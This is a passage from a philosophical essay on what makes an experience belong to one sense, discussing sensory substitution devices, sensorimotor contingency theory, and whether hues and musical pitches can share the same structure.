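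Block replied to Hurley and Noë in "Tactile Sensation via Spatial Perception" (2003). As Deroy and Auvray describe his position, using a TVSS remains a form of tactile perception. People often add that the user feels the vibrations and infers what is in front of the camera, but this is a separate and less plausible claim. One of White and colleagues' users, a psychologist blind from birth, had taught students for years that objects take up a larger visual angle as they come closer. When he felt this happen on his back, it came to him as a sudden realisation. If using the TVSS were just a matter of applying rules to sensations, he should have found nothing new in it. Trained users' rapid answers also suggest that they don't work things out step by step, though practised inference can be very fast.

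The claim that the experience keeps the quality of touch or hearing is better supported. Participants rated the vOICe as very much like hearing in every task. In Pesnot Lerousseau and colleagues' experiment, people who were better at telling sounds apart also did better in training (r = 0.70). Haigh and colleagues found that novices with more musical training could make out finer detail, whereas the vividness of their visual imagery made no clear difference. However, these results come from beginners. Experience is most likely to have changed in people who have used a device for years, and Guarniero, P.F. and GB all deny that they simply feel or hear.

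Perhaps the experience belongs to neither the old modality nor the new one. In 2009 Auvray and the philosopher Erik Myin proposed the term "sensorimotor extension" instead of substitution. GB described the EyeMusic as a "whole new space" and said that one needed to develop a new organ for it, and some of the vOICe's users compare it to a sonar sense. It's unclear what they are comparing the experience with, since none of them has ever had a sonar sense. They may only mean that they find out where things are from sounds, which echolocators already do by hearing. A familiar sound together with a familiar kind of image would also seem novel without belonging to a new modality. Ward and Meijer suggest something similar, that their users have acquired a form of synaesthesia, although Pesnot Lerousseau and colleagues deny that the experience meets the usual criteria for it.

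Helmholtz's test could make the idea of a new modality more precise. Suppose experimenters gradually scrambled the pattern on a trained user's back until it was only buzzing. If the user's experience changed by small steps from that of an object in the room to that of a tickle on the skin, the original experience would be a kind of touch, however unusual. If it changed abruptly at some point into something that didn't resemble what came before at all, that would be a reason to call the original experience something other than touch. The user would have to report these changes accurately, and a sudden loss of recognition might easily look like a change of modality.

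Deroy and Auvray reject the assumption behind all these views, that using a device must be like using one of the senses. They compare it to reading. A child learning to read already knows how to get from the sound of a word to its meaning, and builds a second route from the look of the word to the same meaning. In their view, a vOICe user similarly learns to get from sounds to objects and shapes already known through other senses. This explains why learning takes effort, why explicit teaching of the code helps, and why users in one experiment were faster to identify new objects from categories they had trained on. The reading model also predicts that users will overlook a small error in the soundscape of a familiar object, as readers overlook the misspelling in "jugde".

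The comparison with reading suits the vOICe better than the chair, as Deroy and Auvray say, because shapes on the skin hardly need decoding. One of White and colleagues' beginners correctly described a hollow tetrahedron, including the shape of the space inside it, which doesn't sound like using a learned code to identify a familiar object. Users of the chair also report objects in front of them, whereas letters on a page don't seem to be where the things they describe are. The model also leaves largely unanswered the question of what distinguishes the senses. Someone who reads a novel sees the print and may also imagine a voice, and we can still ask what makes one visual and the other auditory. So Deroy and Auvray go too far when they say that substitution devices have no relevance to how we distinguish the senses. If a practised user hears a tone and has an image of a line, we need to explain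 what makes the image visual just as much as we would for someone who saw the line.

### Spatial structure without sight

Users can evidently perceive or work out shape and position without anything visual-like. *Visuo-spatial imagery in dreams of congenitally and early blind* (Ilic, Bertani and colleagues, 2023) reviews an experiment in which early-blind, late-blind and sighted people recognised patterns about equally well. All 27 sighted people and nine of the ten late-blind people used a visual strategy, but nine of the ten early-blind people kept track of coordinates instead. The paper's term "visuo-spatial" covers both strategies, so it is easy to mistake evidence of one for evidence of the other.

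The distinction matters to a structuralist because the chair copies the spatial relations of an image almost perfectly. If those relations were enough to make an experience visual, even a beginner with a fixed camera should see the circle vibrating on their back, but White and colleagues' subjects felt it there instead. A structuralist can answer that the structure of sight also includes colours and degrees of brightness. A pattern of points that are either on or off has nothing corresponding to the difference between red and green. On this view, the chair never gave anyone the full structure of sight, so its users' experiences do not test whether that structure is enough.

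Some of the most vivid reports of visual experience, though, come from users of the vOICe, whose sounds preserve the relations in an image less well than the chair does. This is odd if structuralism is right. The comparison isn't fair, because P.F. and the other user in Ward and Meijer's study had worn the vOICe for years, whereas the chair stayed in the laboratory. But it suggests that their experiences were visual less because of the signal's structure than because of what their brains could already do with it after years of sight.

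## Do the links between movement and sensation decide the modality?

The vOICe's sounds preserve few of the spatial relations in an image, but they change in a regular way when the user moves the camera. As the user walks towards a doorway, the doorway takes up more of each scan, just as it would take up more of a sighted person's view. In *A sensorimotor account of vision and visual consciousness*, O'Regan and Noë (2001) argued that regularities of this kind make an experience visual. On their view, a signal that changes with the perceiver's movements as visual signals do can produce visual experience even if it doesn't resemble an image, come from the eye or reach the visual cortex.

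O'Regan and Noë compare the brain to a team of engineers who steer an underwater vessel by remote control after a sea monster has mixed up the cables. The lights and dials no longer mean what they used to, but the engineers can work out which lights belong to which sensors by pressing buttons and watching what changes. They think the brain is in a similar position because nothing about a nerve signal in itself marks it as coming from the eye rather than the ear.

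### What movement does to sight and hearing

The table compares the sensorimotor contingencies of sight and hearing. The last column is for a TVSS with a head-mounted camera.

| What happens | Seeing | Hearing | TVSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| You turn your head to the left | the scene swings to the right | the delay between the two ears changes | the pattern shifts as the scene would |
| You move only your eyes | the image shifts and distorts | nothing changes | nothing changes |
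| You blink | the image goes blank | nothing changes | nothing changes |
| You approach an object | its image expands | its sound gets louder at much the same pitch | its pattern expands |
| Something opaque hides the object | it disappears from view | you can often still hear it | its pattern disappears |

Some of these regularities, such as the effect of a blink, come from the sense organ. Others come from the way objects appear to it. You see only the near side of a jug and must walk round it to see a handle on the far side, whereas your hand can enclose most of the jug at once.

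Some regularities hold however the brain codes its input. If your eye moves along a very long straight line, the line keeps falling on the same receptors, so the signal doesn't change. This would be true even if the retina were crumpled or the fibres of the optic nerve were scrambled. The brain could therefore recognise straightness from the signal staying the same as the eye moves, without containing anything straight.

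The account is thus a kind of structuralism about movement and input, and we can state it in the same way as the isomorphism between colours and sounds. Suppose the surroundings are still, and let f(s, m) be the input that follows when a perceiver with input s makes movement m. Let f′ be the corresponding function for a second sense, let g match the first sense's inputs to the second's, and let h do the same for movements. The second sense obeys the same rules if f′(g(s), h(m)) = g(f(s, m)). The inputs could be light on a retina for the first sense and vibration on the back for the second.

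In *Putting the Brakes on Enactive Perception*, Prinz (2006) suspects that explaining modality by the links between movement and sensation is circular. A rule of the form "if you make this movement, you will have that sensation" mentions a sensation, so it seems to assume that we can already tell sensations apart in some other way. The formula avoids this circularity because s stands for physical stimulation, not a sensation.

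According to O'Regan and Noë, seeing requires the perceiver to follow the rules, to have mastered them and to be using that mastery now. A missile's guidance system does this when it allows for the way its target's image shifts with each turn. This mastery is practical knowledge, which people usually can't put into words. To be aware of what they see, people must also use it in thinking and planning.

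Hurley and Noë claim that this approach supplies the explanation that a table matching brain activity to experiences lacks. They think that if we learn that seeing is a way of exploring things that look larger as we approach and block one another from view, we have an "aha" reaction and stop asking why the experience is like seeing. But sighted people already associate these regularities with seeing, so a description of them will bring seeing to mind whether or not it explains the experience, just as a description of spectacles would.

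### A new route outside the body

Hurley and Noë argue that a TVSS gives input a new route outside the body, whereas in the rewired ferrets the new route was inside it. Normally an object has to touch your back to stimulate the skin there, but with a TVSS an object across the room can do so through the camera. From the skin onwards, the signals follow their usual path to the somatosensory cortex. So if a trained user's experience changes from touch-like to visual-like, neither the sense organ nor the cortical area can explain the change. Hurley and Noë think it happens because the input now responds differently to movement. They treat the case as an extended form of deference, in which the experience comes to fit the new distant source.

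The argument depends on the experience becoming like vision, and the evidence for this comes mainly from people who could once see. Prinz adds that one sense can convey what another normally conveys without coming to feel like that other sense. We can learn of smoke from an alarm, but someone born without a sense of smell wouldn't start to smell smoke after learning what the alarm means. The comparison is a little unfair, since an alarm doesn't let anyone explore the smoke by moving about, but it does show that carrying the same information isn't enough to make one sense feel like another.

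The path inside the body may also change. After training, the tongue display activated the visual cortex of blind users. *Do Sensory Substitution Devices Extend the Conscious Mind?* notes that it did not do so in sighted people. If something similar happens in blind users of the TVSS, a new or strengthened pathway could explain a change in their experience.

Even a perfect TVSS would follow only some of the rules of sight, because moving the eyes and blinking have no effect on it. O'Regan and Noë accept this and hold that seeing comes in degrees. They say that TVSS users see, much as colour-blind and one-eyed people do, though TVSS users' experience differs somewhat from ordinary sight. This makes it hard to say how many of the rules a device could fail to follow before its users no longer saw.

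### When should the cortex defer?

Hurley and Noë predict deference if two conditions hold. First, the two kinds of experience must normally go with different patterns of contingency, which the rerouting changes systematically. Second, the person must be able to explore the new pattern and learn how it relates to the old one. They predict dominance if the person stays passive, or if the new input causes "dangling" activity, which has little connection with movement or the other senses. On this view, deference is normal and dominance is the exception, which reverses du Bois-Reymond's assumption.

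They apply this to amputees who feel a touch to the face on a missing hand. On their account, the cortex dominates because an experimenter does the stroking, which leaves the resulting activity dangling. They predict that the feeling in the hand would go away if the amputees stroked their own faces while watching in a mirror. But some amputees notice the feeling while shaving, when they are touching their own face and probably looking in a mirror. This counts against the prediction, though perhaps not much, since input from the face may never take over the hand area of the cortex.

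Hurley and Noë also wondered what blind Braille readers would feel if a magnetic pulse reached their visual cortex while they weren't reading. Later experiments found that some felt a touch in their fingers. The activity a pulse causes is a clear case of dangling, because the person's movements don't produce or alter it. If the visual cortex itself produced the feeling of touch, it must have taken on this role earlier, perhaps over years of reading, and didn't need to be part of a loop of action when the pulse arrived.

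The tongue display is a harder case for them. In Braille reading, the source of the input and its contingencies both belong to touch. With the tongue display, the source is still touch but the contingencies are largely those of sight, so the experience should be touch-like if it defers to the source and visual-like if it defers to the contingencies. Kupers and colleagues evoked touches on the tongue, which supports the first prediction. But Briscoe notes that the participants had trained for only a week, which may be too short for any other kind of experience to develop, and people may feel a tingle on the tongue while also perceiving an object in front of them.

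### Must users move the camera themselves?

White and colleagues' users reported objects in front of them only when they moved the camera themselves. Hurley and Noë infer that users must act to learn the new contingencies. Briscoe instead thinks the perceptual system attributes the vibrations to their most probable cause. For a passive user, that is something pressing on the back, as it usually is with touch. When a user turns the camera, the vibrations change with it, which wouldn't happen if an ordinary object were pressing on the back. The user also knows where the camera is pointing and so can tell where the object is. On this explanation, users need information about the camera's position, and moving the camera is only one way to get it.

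A simpler device helps to separate the two explanations. O'Regan and Noë describe work by Lenay in which a person wears a single light sensor on a finger, and hears a beep or feels a vibration when it points at a light. To see how this could reveal distance, suppose the sensor is fixed to the forearm and the upper arm has a length of 1. Let a be the angle between the upper arm and a line pointing out sideways from the shoulder, and c the angle between the forearm and the same line. When the sensor points at a light that is straight ahead of the shoulder at distance L,

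L = sin a − cos a × tan c.

If L is 1, the forearm must turn from 135° to 165° to stay on the light as the upper arm swings from 0° to 60°. If L is 6, it turns only from about 99° to 96°. So a person who keeps the sensor on the light could work out how far away the light is from the angles of the arm.

O'Regan and Noë treat this formula as a law of sensorimotor contingency, but it holds whether the person or an experimenter moves the arm. Briscoe reviews 2010 experiments with a similar device by Siegle and Warren, who conclude that moving the arm helps because it provides information about where the sensor is pointing. An experimenter could test this by using a motor to turn a TVSS user's head and camera together. Briscoe's explanation suggests that the user could come to perceive objects at a distance, but on Hurley and Noë's account this shouldn't happen without active control.

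Some findings already count against the claim that control is necessary. White and colleagues put two upright rods on a slowly rotating table in front of the camera. Some sighted people described the rods as moving in depth the first time they felt the pattern, although they weren't turning the table. They may have drawn on their visual experience, so blind beginners would be a better test.

Research on prisms that shift the whole scene sideways has led to a similar conclusion, that active movement helps people adapt but isn't necessary. Held and Hein found that people adapted when they moved a hand themselves while watching it, but not when an experimenter moved it. According to Briscoe, later researchers found that people also adapted after passive movement, and even when they kept still, if the mismatch between where they saw their hand and where they felt it was conspicuous. Active movement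 helps by making this mismatch easier to notice.

### Goggles that swap left and right

Hurley and Noë give goggles that reverse left and right as another example of external rerouting. Signals from an object on the right reach the part of the visual cortex that normally deals with the left. At first the wearer's right hand looks as if it is on the left, and the world seems to swing about when the head turns. With enough practice, wearers can ride a bicycle.

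James Taylor, who reported on such training in 1962, believed that vision itself had adapted. On the eighth day, his subject walked round a chair while touching it with his body, and saw it at once where he felt it, though it looked rather ghostly there, and on the opposite side. In time, things on the left looked as if they were on the left. Different skills adapted separately. After much cycling, buildings appeared on the correct side while the writing on their signs was still reversed.

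Charles Harris thought that the view through the goggles stays reversed and that the felt position of the body changes to agree with it. The right hand then both looks and feels as if it is on the left. The wearer also gets used to the reversed view, much as mirror writing can come to seem normal with practice.

Vision can change where people feel their hand is. In an experiment that Hurley and Noë mention, people watched a brush stroke a rubber hand while another brush stroked their own hidden hand in time with it. Afterwards, when they closed their eyes and tried to point to the hidden hand, they pointed too far towards the rubber one. Prinz also cites brain studies of adaptation to prisms that found the important changes in areas that deal with the body, not in the visual cortex. He compares people who have adapted to prisms to people combing their hair in front of a mirror, who reach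 for their own heads although the hair still looks as if it is in front of them.

Taylor's chair is harder for Harris to explain, because a change in felt position shouldn't make anyone see a second chair. Prinz suggests that people picture what they expect to see next, and that with goggles this picture no longer matches the scene. That mismatch would explain a double image, but the explanation makes vision depend at least partly on what the wearer expects to see when moving.

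Hurley and Noë object that a change in felt position alone would cause mistakes. A woman who wears her wedding ring on her left hand would move it to her right, because that hand now looks and feels like the left one. Avoiding this would take a second illusion that made the hand seem to be the right one again. Hurley and Noë argue that if the two illusions cancelled out in everything she could do, they would also cancel out in what her experience was like. But they present this as a prediction of their theory, so it isn't independent evidence for that theory.

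*Hurley's Transcendental Enactivism* suggests that vision and the felt position of the body may both adapt, so we needn't choose between Taylor and Harris. But even if Taylor was right, the goggles changed only where things looked to be. The wearers' experience was visual throughout, so the experiments are evidence about the qualities of sight, not about what makes an experience visual.

### Colours evoked by spoken words

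Some synaesthetes see a colour when they hear a word. Hurley and Noë cite brain scans by Nunn and colleagues (2002), who found that spoken words activated a colour area of the visual cortex in these synaesthetes but not in other people. The psychologist Jeffrey Gray, who took part in that study, argued that such cases count against theories that tie the kind of experience to its function.

The case is a particular problem for the sensorimotor account of colour. According to O'Regan and Noë, a patch looks red because of how the input changes as the eyes move. Yellowish pigment near the centre of the retina absorbs some short-wavelength light, and colour receptors thin out towards the edge, so looking away from a red patch changes the signal in a characteristic way. If the word "Wednesday" makes someone see yellow, that yellow doesn't come from light on the retina, so moving the eyes produces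 none of these changes. The synaesthete can produce it by saying the word and prevent it by blocking their ears, as with a sound. If the links between movement and sensation fixed the modality, the experience should be auditory, or at least become so over a lifetime, but it remains visual.

Hurley and Noë admit they have no worked-out explanation. They suggest that synaesthetic colours may dangle, and cite experiments in which people who see letters as coloured took longer to name the colour of a patch if they had just seen a letter that evokes a different colour. The delay disappeared when the letter appeared too briefly for them to notice, although an unnoticed letter still affected how quickly they named another letter. So synaesthetic colours seem to lack some of the connections that ordinary colours have.

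Even if these colours do dangle, this explains only why they don't become auditory, not why they are visual. If contingencies make an experience visual, activity outside any pattern of contingencies should be neither visual nor auditory. But Hurley and Noë expect such activity to produce the kind of experience that the area normally produces. They therefore seem to concede that the area can supply the modality by itself, at least once it has been used for seeing.

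A defender could reply that hearing the word activates knowledge of colours that the synaesthete gained by looking at coloured things. This would explain why the experience is visual, but the knowledge would then affect the experience while none of the changes in input that it is about were occurring.

Prinz avoids the problem by denying that synaesthesia is a case of plasticity, since both senses are intact and one activates the other. He can then keep the proposal that the cortex defers when its new input comes from another sense and dominates when it comes from the same sense. He suggests that a large-scale takeover by another sense may change how the cells behave. But dominance between senses still seems to occur in the blind person who saw flashes on hearing sounds.

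### Seeing without moving

If seeing requires movement, paralysis should interfere with it. Prinz points out that people can still see after a spinal injury, with paralysed eye muscles, or when disease has destroyed the parts of the brain that control movement. Infants whose muscles have wasted away also understand visual space normally. Few of these people are completely unable to move, since many can still turn their eyes or heads. But they have far fewer ways to explore, and they don't seem to see any less.

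O'Regan and Noë can reply that seeing depends on knowing what would follow from a movement, not on making it. They borrow an example from the scientist Donald MacKay. A person who holds a bottle without moving their hand gets little new input from the skin but still feels a whole bottle, because the brain is ready for the changes that sliding the hand would bring. A paralysed person might similarly still know how movement would change what they see.

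The reply works for someone who could once move, but it makes the link with action much looser. Prinz observes that we can learn how an object looks from different sides by watching it turn while we stay still, so this knowledge needn't involve moving the body. The attempt to move can still affect what people see. *Hurley's Transcendental Enactivism* mentions a person with a paralysed eye who saw movement, possibly because the brain had registered a command to move the eye. The command seems to have changed what the person saw, but not whether the experience was visual.

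Dreams are a more radical test, because the sleeper lies still with closed eyes. Loorits (2019), in *Phenomenal Consciousness as a Structure in Our Brains*, uses them to argue that experience is located in the brain. He reports the reply that someone who dreams of a tomato is disposed to act as if a tomato were nearby. But if a disposition is enough, an experience can be visual without an actual exchange between movement and input. O'Regan and Noë remark that blinking makes no difference in a dream, and that this makes us feel that something unusual is happening. Many dreamers notice nothing odd until they wake, and a visual experience that seemed strange would still be visual.

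### Constituent, cause or sign?

The contingencies are at least a good sign of the modality. In ordinary life, if an experience stops when you shut your eyes and returns when you open them, it is almost certainly visual. They are not a reliable sign in synaesthesia, where a visual experience can follow the contingencies of hearing, or in dreams, where experiences follow the contingencies of neither sense.

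The links between movement and sensation may also help to cause the modality while the brain is learning. The touches that blind people felt in their fingers, if the visual cortex produced them, suggest that what an area's activity feels like can depend on how the area has been used. But none of the experiments shows that movement was the important part of that use. In the ferrets and the Braille readers, the source and pattern of the input changed along with how it depended on movement. Held and Hein raised pairs of kittens in the dark except for a short time each day, when one kitten walked about and pulled the other in a cradle. The kitten in the cradle later had trouble guiding its paws by sight but, as Prinz says, it could still see. Moving about therefore seems to have taught the other kitten how to use sight, but not to have made its experience visual.

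The claim that the contingencies constitute the modality is the least well supported. It can't mean that an experience is visual only while movement and input are actually linked, because magnetic pulses, synaesthesia and dreams all produce visual experiences without the appropriate link. Prinz argues more generally that influencing an experience isn't the same as constituting it. Watching a speaker's lips can change which syllable we hear, but that doesn't make sight part of hearing. *Hurley's Transcendental Enactivism* notes that Hurley herself warned against inferring too quickly from causal links between input and output that perception essentially depends on action.

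A weaker version holds that stored knowledge of the contingencies makes an experience visual, even when nothing is moving. This is compatible with dreams, and perhaps with synaesthesia, but it is hard to distinguish from the causal view, because both imply that earlier exploration left the brain in a state that is now enough for a visual experience. According to *Do Sensory Substitution Devices Extend the Conscious Mind?*, the philosopher Andy Clark accepts that contingencies might help us sort experiences into kinds, but denies that this reveals what physically produces them.

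The two views would disagree about a brain that had the right internal organisation without ever having explored anything. A cortical implant in someone blind from birth would help decide between them only if the first pulse produced a flash, since the person would never have learned how visual sensations change with movement, and so that learning couldn't be what made the flash visual. If the pulse felt like a touch, the result would fit both views, because years of using that cortex for touch could have caused the feeling or could be part of what makes it a feeling of touch.

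## Can two senses have the same structure?

Sensorimotor contingencies are one kind of structure, and the pattern of similarities among experiences is another. If this pattern makes an experience visual, no other sense can have the same pattern. The invented table of dissimilarities matched only three colours with three sounds, so a structuralist needs to know how much of sight we can match with hearing.

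### Bright lights and loud noises

The simplest structure is a scale with two ends. We can order lights from dim to bright and noises from soft to loud. If we take five lights of different brightness and five noises of different loudness, exactly one matching preserves the order. It pairs the dimmest light with the softest noise, the next dimmest with the next softest, and so on.

People can find such matches themselves, in a task psychologists call cross-modality matching. Stevens and Marks (1965), in *Cross-modality matching of brightness and loudness*, had people adjust a light until its brightness seemed to match the loudness of a noise, and also adjust a noise to match a light. Researchers still repeat the experiment, as in *Cross-modal matching of brightness and loudness and internal references*.

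We can predict the matches from separate measurements of each sense. Loudness grows roughly as the 0.3 power of a sound's physical intensity, I, and brightness roughly as the one-third power of a light's intensity, L. In suitable units, a light and a sound seem equally intense when

L^(1/3) = I^0.3, so L = I^0.9.

If a sound becomes ten times as intense, it seems about twice as loud, and a light must become about eight times as intense for its brightness to keep matching the loudness. According to *Cross-modal commutativity of magnitude productions of loudness and brightness* (2021), the few direct tests of such predictions have confirmed them.

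In the 2021 experiment, 20 people produced ratios between senses rather than only equal intensities, such as making a noise three times as loud as a grey square was bright. If both senses share one scale of intensity, doubling and then tripling should lead to the same level as tripling and then doubling. The two orders gave significantly different results in only seven of 40 tests, and about four would be expected to by chance. But doubling and tripling gave a significantly different result from a single sixfold increase in 17 of 40 tests. People seem to have used a common scale fairly consistently, although what they called three times as intense may not have been a threefold increase in any quantity.

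The experimenters excluded one further participant because she had sometimes judged how dark the square was instead of how bright. Her mistake inverted the scale but left the distances between its points unchanged. To rule out the inverted matching, we have to specify that brightness and loudness both run from less to more. S. S. Stevens, the psychologist who made cross-modality matching central to the study of sensation (not the Stevens of the 1965 experiment), called scales of this kind "prothetic".

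Erich von Hornbostel concluded from matches between the senses that all the senses share a quality of brightness. *What, if anything, can be considered an amodal sensory dimension?* describes how he had three people match both notes of different pitch and smells to shades of grey. The matches seemed to be transitive, meaning that a note and a smell matched to the same grey also matched each other. Von Hornbostel claimed that anyone could find the note on a piano "which sounds as bright as lilac smells".

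But we should expect transitivity if people match by position on a scale. If a note is a third of the way up its scale and a smell is a third of the way up its own, people will match both to a grey a third of the way up. *Coloured hearing, colour music, colour organs* quotes a similar objection from a psychologist called Cohen, that a match might involve only the same relative position on "two wholly independent scales". The choice of stimuli also seems to affect the matches. Oelert, of the University of Tübingen, says people's adjustments tend to drift towards the middle of the range.

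Brightness and loudness can have the same structure, at least approximately, without feeling alike. This isn't much of a threat to structuralism, because visual experiences differ in many ways besides brightness. A structural match between colours and musical notes would be a greater threat.

### Twelve hues and twelve notes

Hues form a circle. You can go from red through yellow, green, blue and violet back to red. Musical notes also form a circle if we ignore which octave they are in. If you go up twelve equal steps, or semitones, from C, you reach another C, which sounds higher but in some way the same. Musicians call all the Cs together a pitch class. Spence and Di Stefano (2023), in *Sensory translation between audition and vision*, cite the view that hue and pitch are the only circular dimensions in perception.

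Let us idealise both circles as 12 evenly spaced points, numbered from 0 to 11. The distance between points i and j is the number of steps between them by the shorter way round:

d(i, j) = min(|i − j|, 12 − |i − j|).

The table gives two ways of matching the hues with the pitch classes.

| Number | Hue | Matching A | Matching B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | red | C | G♯ |
| 1 | orange | C♯ | G |
| 2 | yellow | D | F♯ |
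| 3 | yellow-green | D♯ | F |
| 4 | green | E | E |
| 5 | sea green | F | D♯ |
| 6 | blue-green | F♯ | D |
| 7 | sky blue | G | C♯ |
| 8 | blue | G♯ | C |
| 9 | violet | A | B |
| 10 | magenta | A♯ | A♯ |
| 11 | crimson | B | A |

Red is hue 0 and magenta is hue 10, so they are two steps apart on the circle of 12. Matching A pairs them with C and A♯, and matching B pairs them with G♯ and A♯. Both pairs of notes are two semitones apart. The two matchings also preserve the distance between every other pair of hues. If C is note 0, matching A sends hue i to note i, and matching B sends it to note 8 − i, adding 12 if the result is negative. Distances stay the same when every point moves the same number of steps round the circle or when the direction is reversed.

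Exactly 24 of the 479,001,600 ways of pairing the 12 hues with the 12 pitch classes preserve every distance. Red can go with any of the 12 pitch classes. Orange is one step from red, so it must go with one of the two neighbours of red's partner. These two choices determine the remaining pairs, because yellow's partner must be one step from orange's and two from red's, and so on round the circle. This gives 12 × 2 = 24 matchings.

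From any point, the distances to the points round the circle are 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1. You couldn't tell from these distances alone whether the items were colours or sounds. Even if you knew they were colours, you couldn't tell which item was which hue, because every hue has the same set of distances to the others.

Perhaps this is why people who have tried to turn music into colour have rarely agreed. In the pairings that Spence and Di Stefano list, Isaac Newton began with red for C and moved through orange and yellow to violet as the notes rose. The French Jesuit Louis Bertrand Castel began with blue for C and went the other way, through green and yellow to red. Apart from their spacing, these pairings resemble matchings A and B, and nothing in the two circles favours either. Experimental psychologists have also had little success finding a link between hue and pitch that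 most people share. Brightness and loudness are easier to match because both scales have a top and a bottom.

The agreement between the distances may depend on our choice to count in steps. If we counted just noticeable differences instead, each step between hues might come to five units and each step between notes to 20. Kleiner and Ludwig (2023), in *What is a Mathematical Structure of Conscious Experience?*, use this kind of rescaling to argue that a structure can describe experience without belonging to it. In their view, it belongs to experience only if some aspect of experience changes exactly when the structure does. An absolute distance of five units probably fails this test, but the relation we notice when yellow looks more like orange than like blue may well pass it. Even if we preserve only comparisons of this kind, the same 24 matchings remain, because the distances between different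 items in each circle take six values, and the only way to match six values in order is to pair the smallest with the smallest and so on up.

### What the circles leave out

Colours also differ in lightness and in saturation, which is how vivid or greyish they are. We could try to extend the match by pairing lightness with loudness, and saturation with how clearly a sound has a pitch. A vivid red fades through duller reds to a grey with no hue, much as a pure note can fade into a hiss with no pitch. This works better than one might expect, but it fails because the most vivid yellow is light and the most vivid blue is dark, whereas no pitch class is clearest only when loud. The ear is more sensitive at some frequencies than at others, but each pitch class recurs in every octave, so this hardly favours any one of them. The irregularity among colours also helps a structuralist to identify yellow,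 because once lightness and saturation are included, yellow and blue are related differently to the other colours.

Real hues may not be evenly spaced either. Suppose green and sea green were only half as different as other neighbours. No matching with 12 evenly spaced notes would then preserve every distance, but 24 matchings would still preserve the order of the hues round the circle. Whether uneven spacing breaks the match therefore depends on whether exact distances matter to what colours look like, or only their order.

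Pitch has something that hue lacks, because notes an octave apart share a pitch class but differ in height. The psychologist Roger Shepard represented this by a helix, which Maier and Tsuchiya call the textbook model. The notes go round like steps on a spiral staircase, and each note lies directly above the one an octave lower. If the helix has a radius of 1 and rises by 1 every octave, the distance between notes k semitones apart is

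√(4 sin²(15k°) + (k/12)²).

Notes half an octave apart are then at a distance of 2.06, and notes a whole octave apart are at a distance of only 1. Hues don't repeat at a higher level in this way, since going once round the colour circle from red brings you back to the same red. Helmholtz noted in *The Facts in Perception* that the ear responds to about ten octaves of sound, whereas the frequencies of visible light span only a musical sixth, less than one octave.

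We could imitate the helix in colour by getting lighter as we go round the hues, so that successive Cs matched dark red, medium red and pink. But this would match all the notes with only some of the colours, leaving out others such as most of those that differ in hue but not in lightness, and an isomorphism has to use every member of both sets. We could instead change the sounds, using the artificial tones Shepard devised. Each contains the same note in many octaves at once, so listeners can hear the pitch class but not a definite height. The 12-point example fits these tones much better than it fits piano notes.

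Pitch may not have a single structure. Isaac (2014), in *Structural Realism for Secondary Qualities*, points out that people judge pitches differently in musical and non-musical settings. When people hear pure tones in random order, they judge pitches along a line from low to high, with more noticeable steps in some octaves than in others. In a musical setting, they hear all octaves as equally large. They also hear notes a fifth apart, such as C and G, as close together, although these are five steps apart on our circle, where the greatest distance is six.

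We could rearrange the notes by fifths, pairing red with C, orange with G, yellow with D and so on. But C♯ would then go with sky blue, five steps from red, and notes a semitone apart would have distant hues. Shepard combined a circle of semitones with a circle of fifths to form a torus, the shape of a ring doughnut. No matching with a single circle of hues can capture both the semitone and the fifth relationships.

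When a listener stops comparing isolated tones and begins to follow a tune, the similarities among the pitches change, but the listener is still hearing. This is a difficulty for anyone who thinks that similarities within a sense determine its modality. A structuralist could reply that only the order from low to high matters, and that this order is the same in both settings. But many other qualities, including brightness, are also ordered from less to more, so that order alone doesn't distinguish hearing from sight.

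### Lights that blend and notes that don't

Helmholtz described another difference between sight and hearing. Red light mixed with greenish blue can look exactly the same white as yellow mixed with ultramarine or greenish yellow mixed with violet, but no two chords made of different notes sound alike. Helmholtz remarked that if the ear worked like the eye, C and F together would sound like D and G, or like E and A.

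In the 12-point example, his three pairs of colours lie opposite each other, at 0 and 6, 2 and 8, and 3 and 9. If we idealise a little further, all six opposite pairs mix to make the same white, but the six corresponding pairs of notes, such as C with F♯ and D with G♯, make six different chords. So none of the 24 matchings preserves the results of mixing two items.

We can also state the difference between hues and pitch classes without mentioning physical mixtures. Mixing may be a fact about lights and not part of the structure of experience, since someone who sees white doesn't experience it as red combined with blue-green. Even so, you can hear C and E at once from the same loudspeaker and pick out each note, but you can't see the same spot as red all over and yellow all over at once. At best you see an orange that looks somewhat reddish and somewhat yellowish. None of the 66 pairs of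 different hues on the circle can appear together at one spot while both remain distinct. Most people can hear both notes in many of the corresponding 66 pairs of pitch classes, and a trained musician can do so in all of them, so renumbering the hues or the notes can't remove the mismatch.

Human sight and hearing therefore almost certainly differ in structure, provided we include enough of it. Structuralism requires this difference, but it might not be what makes one of them sight. If an eye analysed light as finely as the ear analyses sound, its owner could pick out red and yellow in the same patch. Colour vision would then lack one of the features that distinguish it from hearing, yet it seems quite possible that the owner would still see. Helmholtz attributed such differences to how the nerves respond, and an account of how nerves separate signals doesn't settle what the resulting experience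 is like.

### Helmholtz's rule sorts experiences without naming them

Instead of comparing whole structures, we could look for one structural feature that defines a modality. Helmholtz tried to do this with his rule that no series of intermediate sensations leads from one sense to another. He also thought that qualities of different senses have no degree of similarity at all, so it makes no sense to ask whether sweet is more like blue or more like red. The psychologist Wilhelm Wundt adopted much the same rule. His *Outlines of Psychology* (1897) divides sensations into separate systems, such as pressure, tone and light, with no transition between them.

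We can apply the rule to the 12 hues and 12 pitch classes by putting them all in one collection and drawing a line between any two that are a single step apart. The lines form two separate rings. Two items belong to the same modality if a path of lines connects them. This correctly groups red with green, and C with F♯, although the two items in each pair are not at all similar.

From Helmholtz's rule, we can work out that there are two modalities and which items belong together, but not which ring is sight. We can rearrange each ring in 24 ways without breaking a line, and we can also swap the rings, so 24 × 24 × 2 = 1,152 rearrangements preserve the pattern of lines. Half of them put every colour where a sound used to be. If we added some of the irregularities of real colours, the rings would differ in shape and we could tell them apart. But we would be using those irregularities rather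 than Helmholtz's rule, and we would still need a reason to call one of the shapes visual.

Helmholtz accepted Müller's law, so for him an experience was visual because it came from exciting the optic nerve. He didn't expect his rule for grouping experiences to identify which group was visual. A structuralist who adopts the rule without his physiology can sort experiences into groups but can't say which sense each group belongs to.

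Even the grouping of sensations into senses depends on what counts as a small step. If we allow only tiny steps, a gap within a sense could split it into two. Warmth and pressure may be an example. People usually assign both to touch, but it's hard to think of a sensation halfway between them. Helmholtz used warm as an example of a separate modality, alongside blue, sweet and high-pitched. This may be a good way to count the senses, but it gives more than the usual five.

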